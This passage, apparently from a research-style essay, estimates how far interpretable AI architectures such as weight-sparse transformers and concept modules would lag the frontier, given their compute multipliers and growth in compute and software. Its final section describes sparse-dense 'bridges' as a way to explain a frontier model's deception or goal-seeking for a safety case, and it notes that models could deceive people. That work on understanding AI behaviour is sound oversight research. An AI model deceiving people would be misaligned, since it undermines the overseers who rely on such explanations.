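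Even the richest companies can't get as much compute as they want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI was expected to reach nearly $700 billion for the year, and that this still wouldn't meet demand. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. New capacity is also slow to add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

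But a single training run is only part of a developer's compute budget, which also covers experiments, smaller models and serving users. If the largest run takes a tenth of the budget, doubling its compute adds 10% to the total, which a company whose budget triples in a year could absorb. Multiplying the run's compute by 100 raises the total to 10.9 times its original size, so a $50 billion budget would become $545 billion, not far below the cloud companies' combined spending. The tenth is only an illustration, and the real increase would be larger because the developer would also have to run experiments on the new architecture and serve the finished model.

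### How close is close enough

Leading developers already compete with unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. The comparison is loose because Anthropic has expanded quickly since 2025, but it suggests that a company with much less compute than a competitor can still sell a model near the frontier.

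A company with more compute than its rivals could choose a less compute-efficient architecture and still match them, but it would give up its lead. A company with less compute would fall further behind.

### What the comparison has to hold equal

Equal loss is a convenient but not fully reliable substitute for equal capability. At equal FLOPs, Mamba had a lower loss than a transformer but answered far fewer factual questions. A developer would want the two models to match on the tasks its customers care about.

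A comparison that bears on frontier competitiveness should measure cost in dollars or chip-hours. Training FLOPs are a good proxy for that cost with the concept module, but nominal FLOPs are a poor one with weight-sparse transformers. Each design also needs its own tuning.

Testing at large scale matters because a multiplier measured on small models can be far too low. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, it needed 26 times as much. A team that tested only at the smaller budget would have underestimated the multiplier at the larger one by a factor of about four.

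The most relevant comparison is how many chip-hours each design needs to reach the same loss, repeated at several scales, with each design tuned separately and a check on practical tasks. A FLOP-matched sweep can replace it when both designs use the chip about equally efficiently.

### Converting a multiplier into a delay

A compute multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. With compute C, an interpretable model with multiplier m performs like a dense model trained with C/m. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year, leading developers were using C/m some t years ago, where g^t = m. The delay in years is therefore

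t = ln m / ln g

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a multiplier of 2 puts the interpretable model about five months behind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, so a multiplier of 100 puts it 2.6 to 3.3 years behind.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If this software progress cuts that compute by a factor of s each year, a dense model from t years ago had older software as well as less compute, so g × s replaces g in the formula. The second column of delays below uses s = 3. The last column assumes that compute grows only 2.5-fold a year and that software doesn't improve.

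| Multiplier | Compute 5× a year | With software 3× a year | With software 10× a year | Compute 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 9 days | 5 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 7.5 years |

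Steerling's concept module would have a multiplier of 1.04 if its only drawback were its extra arithmetic at 8 billion parameters. OpenAI estimates a multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers. The delay caused by a multiplier lasts for as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. A developer with a multiplier of 2, for example, stays about five months behind even if it trains a new model every month.

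The rate of software progress is very uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which derived it from the falling price of running open models, so it isn't a direct measurement of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar figures. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses that progress is about fourfold a year. Ho prefers about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Its rate would cut the delay for a multiplier of 100 to about ten months, but matching an existing level may be easier than reaching it for the first time.

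### When the conversion fails

The table assumes that software progress helps both architectures equally. If dense models improve threefold a year and the interpretable architecture gains nothing from the same advances, its multiplier triples every year and the architecture falls about five months further behind each year. Ho argues that much recent progress has come from better data, which should help almost any architecture. Steerling, for example, trained on Nvidia's filtered web text as easily as an ordinary transformer could. Faster kernels and better training settings for softmax attention are less likely to carry over.

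The delay also grows if the multiplier rises with scale. In Ho's example, the LSTM's disadvantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If an interpretable architecture followed the same trend and compute grew fivefold a year, its multiplier would almost double every year, and it would fall another five months behind each year. No interpretable design has shown such a trend over a wide range of scales, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOPs. In the Guide Labs sweep, the concept models' disadvantage shrank with compute. But a developer would take a large risk by relying on a multiplier measured on small models.

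Slower growth in compute would lengthen every delay. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a multiplier of 100 would mean a delay of 3.6 years. The largest developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once that share can't rise much further, the growth of their compute will depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate used in the table's last column.

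Software progress might slow at the same time. Ho reports that most of the measured gains between LSTMs and modern transformers came from the transformer itself and Chinchilla's balance between model size and data, and that both changes help more as compute increases. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using more compute. If so, the factors of 5 and 3 aren't independent, and both would fall together.

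### Adapting chips and software

Comparisons on today's machines are arguably unfair to a new architecture, because chips and software adapt to whichever architecture people use. The main obstacle to building a chip for an interpretable architecture is finding customers, rather than paying for development. The top of Hooker's range for developing a chip, $80 million, is 0.16% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Specialised chips can also reach large volumes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips that Google designs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But TPUs specialise in dense matrix multiplication. A chip for an interpretable architecture needs customers before it is worth building, and the architecture may need the chip before it can attract any.

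Software is easier to change. When Riggs said he didn't want to write a kernel for bilinear attention, a reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could already write decent ones. If AI models can do this work well, researchers no longer need a team of specialists to test an unpopular architecture fairly.

This objection is strong for bilinear attention, which was slow partly because of missing software, but much weaker for weight-sparse transformers. The OpenAI team attributes the sparse models' inefficiency to "fundamental constraints", and software that skipped every possible zero would only about halve the compute needed for the team's training method.

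### When text runs out first

Compute might also stop being the scarcest resource. Compute-optimal training splits extra compute about equally between model size and data, so if compute grows fivefold each year, training requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years. People won't write new text that quickly. If suitable text ran out while compute kept growing, the token-matched comparison would become much more relevant. Designs whose main drawback is extra FLOPs per token would look better, and bilinear layers, which need slightly more text, would look worse.

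Developers can also turn spare compute into data, for example by having one model write training text for another, as Nvidia did for part of its collection, so compute keeps much of its value even when human-written text is scarce. A data shortage would probably do more to change which interpretable designs look best than to remove the penalty.

### Serving costs

For a widely used model, lifetime cost can depend mainly on the inference multiplier. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A model that costs 100 times as much to serve is therefore two to three years behind on price. Customers paid those older prices when nothing cheaper was available, but now they can get the same performance for less.

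Which designs are at the greatest disadvantage will depend on how chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If memory and communication keep improving faster than arithmetic, designs that store many weights but use few of them, such as MoE-X, should become cheaper to serve compared with designs that need a lot of arithmetic.

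### Paying for reliability

The second step of the argument assumes that customers mostly want capability. Adebayo (2024), Guide Labs' chief executive, disputes this in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay he revised in March 2026. He points out that people use AI to screen job candidates, assist doctors and search legal documents, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. He mentions lawyers who submitted court decisions that an AI assistant had invented.

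Such a buyer would accept a higher price if the savings from fewer errors exceeded the extra inference cost. Suppose that checking an insurance claim with a dense model costs 10 cents, and that 2% of the checks contain an error that costs $50. The expected cost is $1.10 per claim. An interpretable model with an inference multiplier of 5 would cost 50 cents per check, but if it made half as many errors, the expected cost would fall to $1.00 and the buyer should choose it.

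The assumption about errors is the weak point. Adebayo, who has a commercial interest in the answer, says that suppressing the responsible concepts in Steerling reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than further training on 10,000 labelled examples produced. This is evidence that the concepts give useful control. But 29% is far too high for most of the uses he describes, and a stronger dense model might make fewer mistakes to begin with.

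Regulation could also weaken the competitive argument. If a government required all developers in its jurisdiction to use interpretable models, they would have similar efficiency penalties, so none would fall behind the others. Developers elsewhere would keep their advantage, which is about five months for a multiplier of 2.

### Positions on frontier use

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls OpenAI's weight-sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In its online announcement of the paper, the OpenAI team describes its main goal as "a fully interpretable moderate-sized model", perhaps at the level of GPT-3. The team thinks models of all sizes may share some basic circuit patterns. If they do, researchers could learn these patterns in a readable model and then look for them in frontier models.

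This goal may be feasible. By the 6ND formula, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, so a sparse model with a compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000 would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to match it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train Grok 4. Newer data and methods should lower the requirement, as long as the multiplier doesn't grow with scale.

Keeping such a large model interpretable may be harder than paying for it. The team says this remains a challenge beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues repeated the point in November 2026. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion parameters. The team also acknowledges that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more compute wouldn't help.

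Guide Labs is much more optimistic. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect of their concept module as a small offset, "not a scaling tax", and Adebayo writes that capability and understanding are "not at odds". If the compute multiplier is constant, the delay is too, but the company hasn't published the multiplier. The comparison between Steerling and Nvidia's similar transformer suggested a gap of less than 15-fold in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay could still be as long as 1.7 years, though some of the gap may come from Steerling's diffusion backbone.

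Riggs is between these positions. He thinks tensor transformers might be a viable alternative to ordinary ones, but if they scale much worse, "say 50%", he highly doubts that anyone will deploy them as frontier models. If he means that they need 50% more compute, they would lag by about three months based on compute growth alone, or just under two months with threefold software progress. Two months corresponds to about two points on Epoch AI's index, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. His threshold therefore seems strict if capability is the only concern, though a developer would still need a reason to accept the loss. Riggs also expects that optimising these models for interpretability would reduce their capability further, so the final penalty could exceed the one he measured.

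Riggs doesn't think interpretable models have to match the frontier to be useful. An unreliable model is good enough for writing mathematical proofs, because a computer can check each one and a failure does little harm, but a self-driving car needs high reliability. For particular jobs that need such reliability, he suggests training smaller tensor networks, or distilling them from larger models by training them to imitate those models' outputs. He hopes that reliable specialised models could earn enough to draw investment away from unreliable general ones, so he would put most effort into interpreting the models and only a little into measuring how they scale. He estimated that only four or five people were working on them full-time.

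For a specialised use, a delay can be a single wait instead of a lasting lag, because further progress at the frontier doesn't make a model less useful for the same job. Suppose a hospital has a fixed budget that would be enough to train a dense model good enough for its purpose today. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year. Together with threefold annual software progress, that makes a given capability about 4.5 times cheaper each year. The hospital could afford an interpretable model with a multiplier of 100 after about three years, and one with a multiplier of 1,000 after about four and a half.

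### Bridges between sparse and dense models

The OpenAI team's other strategy is to leave the frontier model dense and train a sparse model to explain it. Bridges connect the two models before every attention module and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, which gives an estimate of the sparse model's activations at the same depth. The decoder uses another matrix to convert sparse activations back to dense ones. A bridge is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its latents are the activations of a working model.

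The sparse model and the bridges train together while the dense model stays fixed. Apart from the weight given to each term, the training loss is

L = L_next token + L_translation + L_dense→sparse + L_sparse→dense

The translation term measures how far each model's translated activations are from the other's real ones. The last two terms penalise any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of two hybrid models. One hybrid runs the dense model's early layers, then a bridge, then the sparse model's later layers, and the other goes in the opposite direction. These two terms matter because a translation with a small average error can still lose details that later layers need.

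Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense modules would work. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP modules, so there are 256 possible mixtures, and the team therefore trained only on hybrids that switch between sparse and dense once.

A bridge can also carry an edit from the sparse model to the dense one, as the team did with quotation marks. The second test, which had the weaker effect, used a channel that was strongly negative on lines of code beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. When the team made this channel more negative on a line beginning with "return", the dense model became more likely to write a colon.

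Both tests used four-layer models. They are evidence that the dense model uses information corresponding to the sparse channels, but the two models could still process that information differently. As further evidence of similarity, the team notes that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. This is weak support, because some tokens are hard for any model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a 2026 design by Drori with a sparse core and a dense output head, which recovers more capability than a fully sparse model. A dense head should be easier to accept than dense layers, since it only converts the final hidden state into scores.

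With bridges, users keep the full capability of the dense model, so the multiplier applies only to the sparse model used to explain it. Explaining everything a frontier model does would still require a sparse model of similar ability, which the team considers too expensive. The team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on texts involving one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use.

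How much compute this saves depends on how much ability the behaviour requires. Suppose the multiplier is 1,000 and the developer will use up to 10% of the dense model's training compute on the explanation. The sparse model can then match only what an ordinary model could learn with one ten-thousandth of the dense model's training compute. This might be enough to explain how a model recognises a request it should refuse. Deception is harder, because a frontier model might draw on much of its general knowledge and planning ability to deceive someone, even in a short text.
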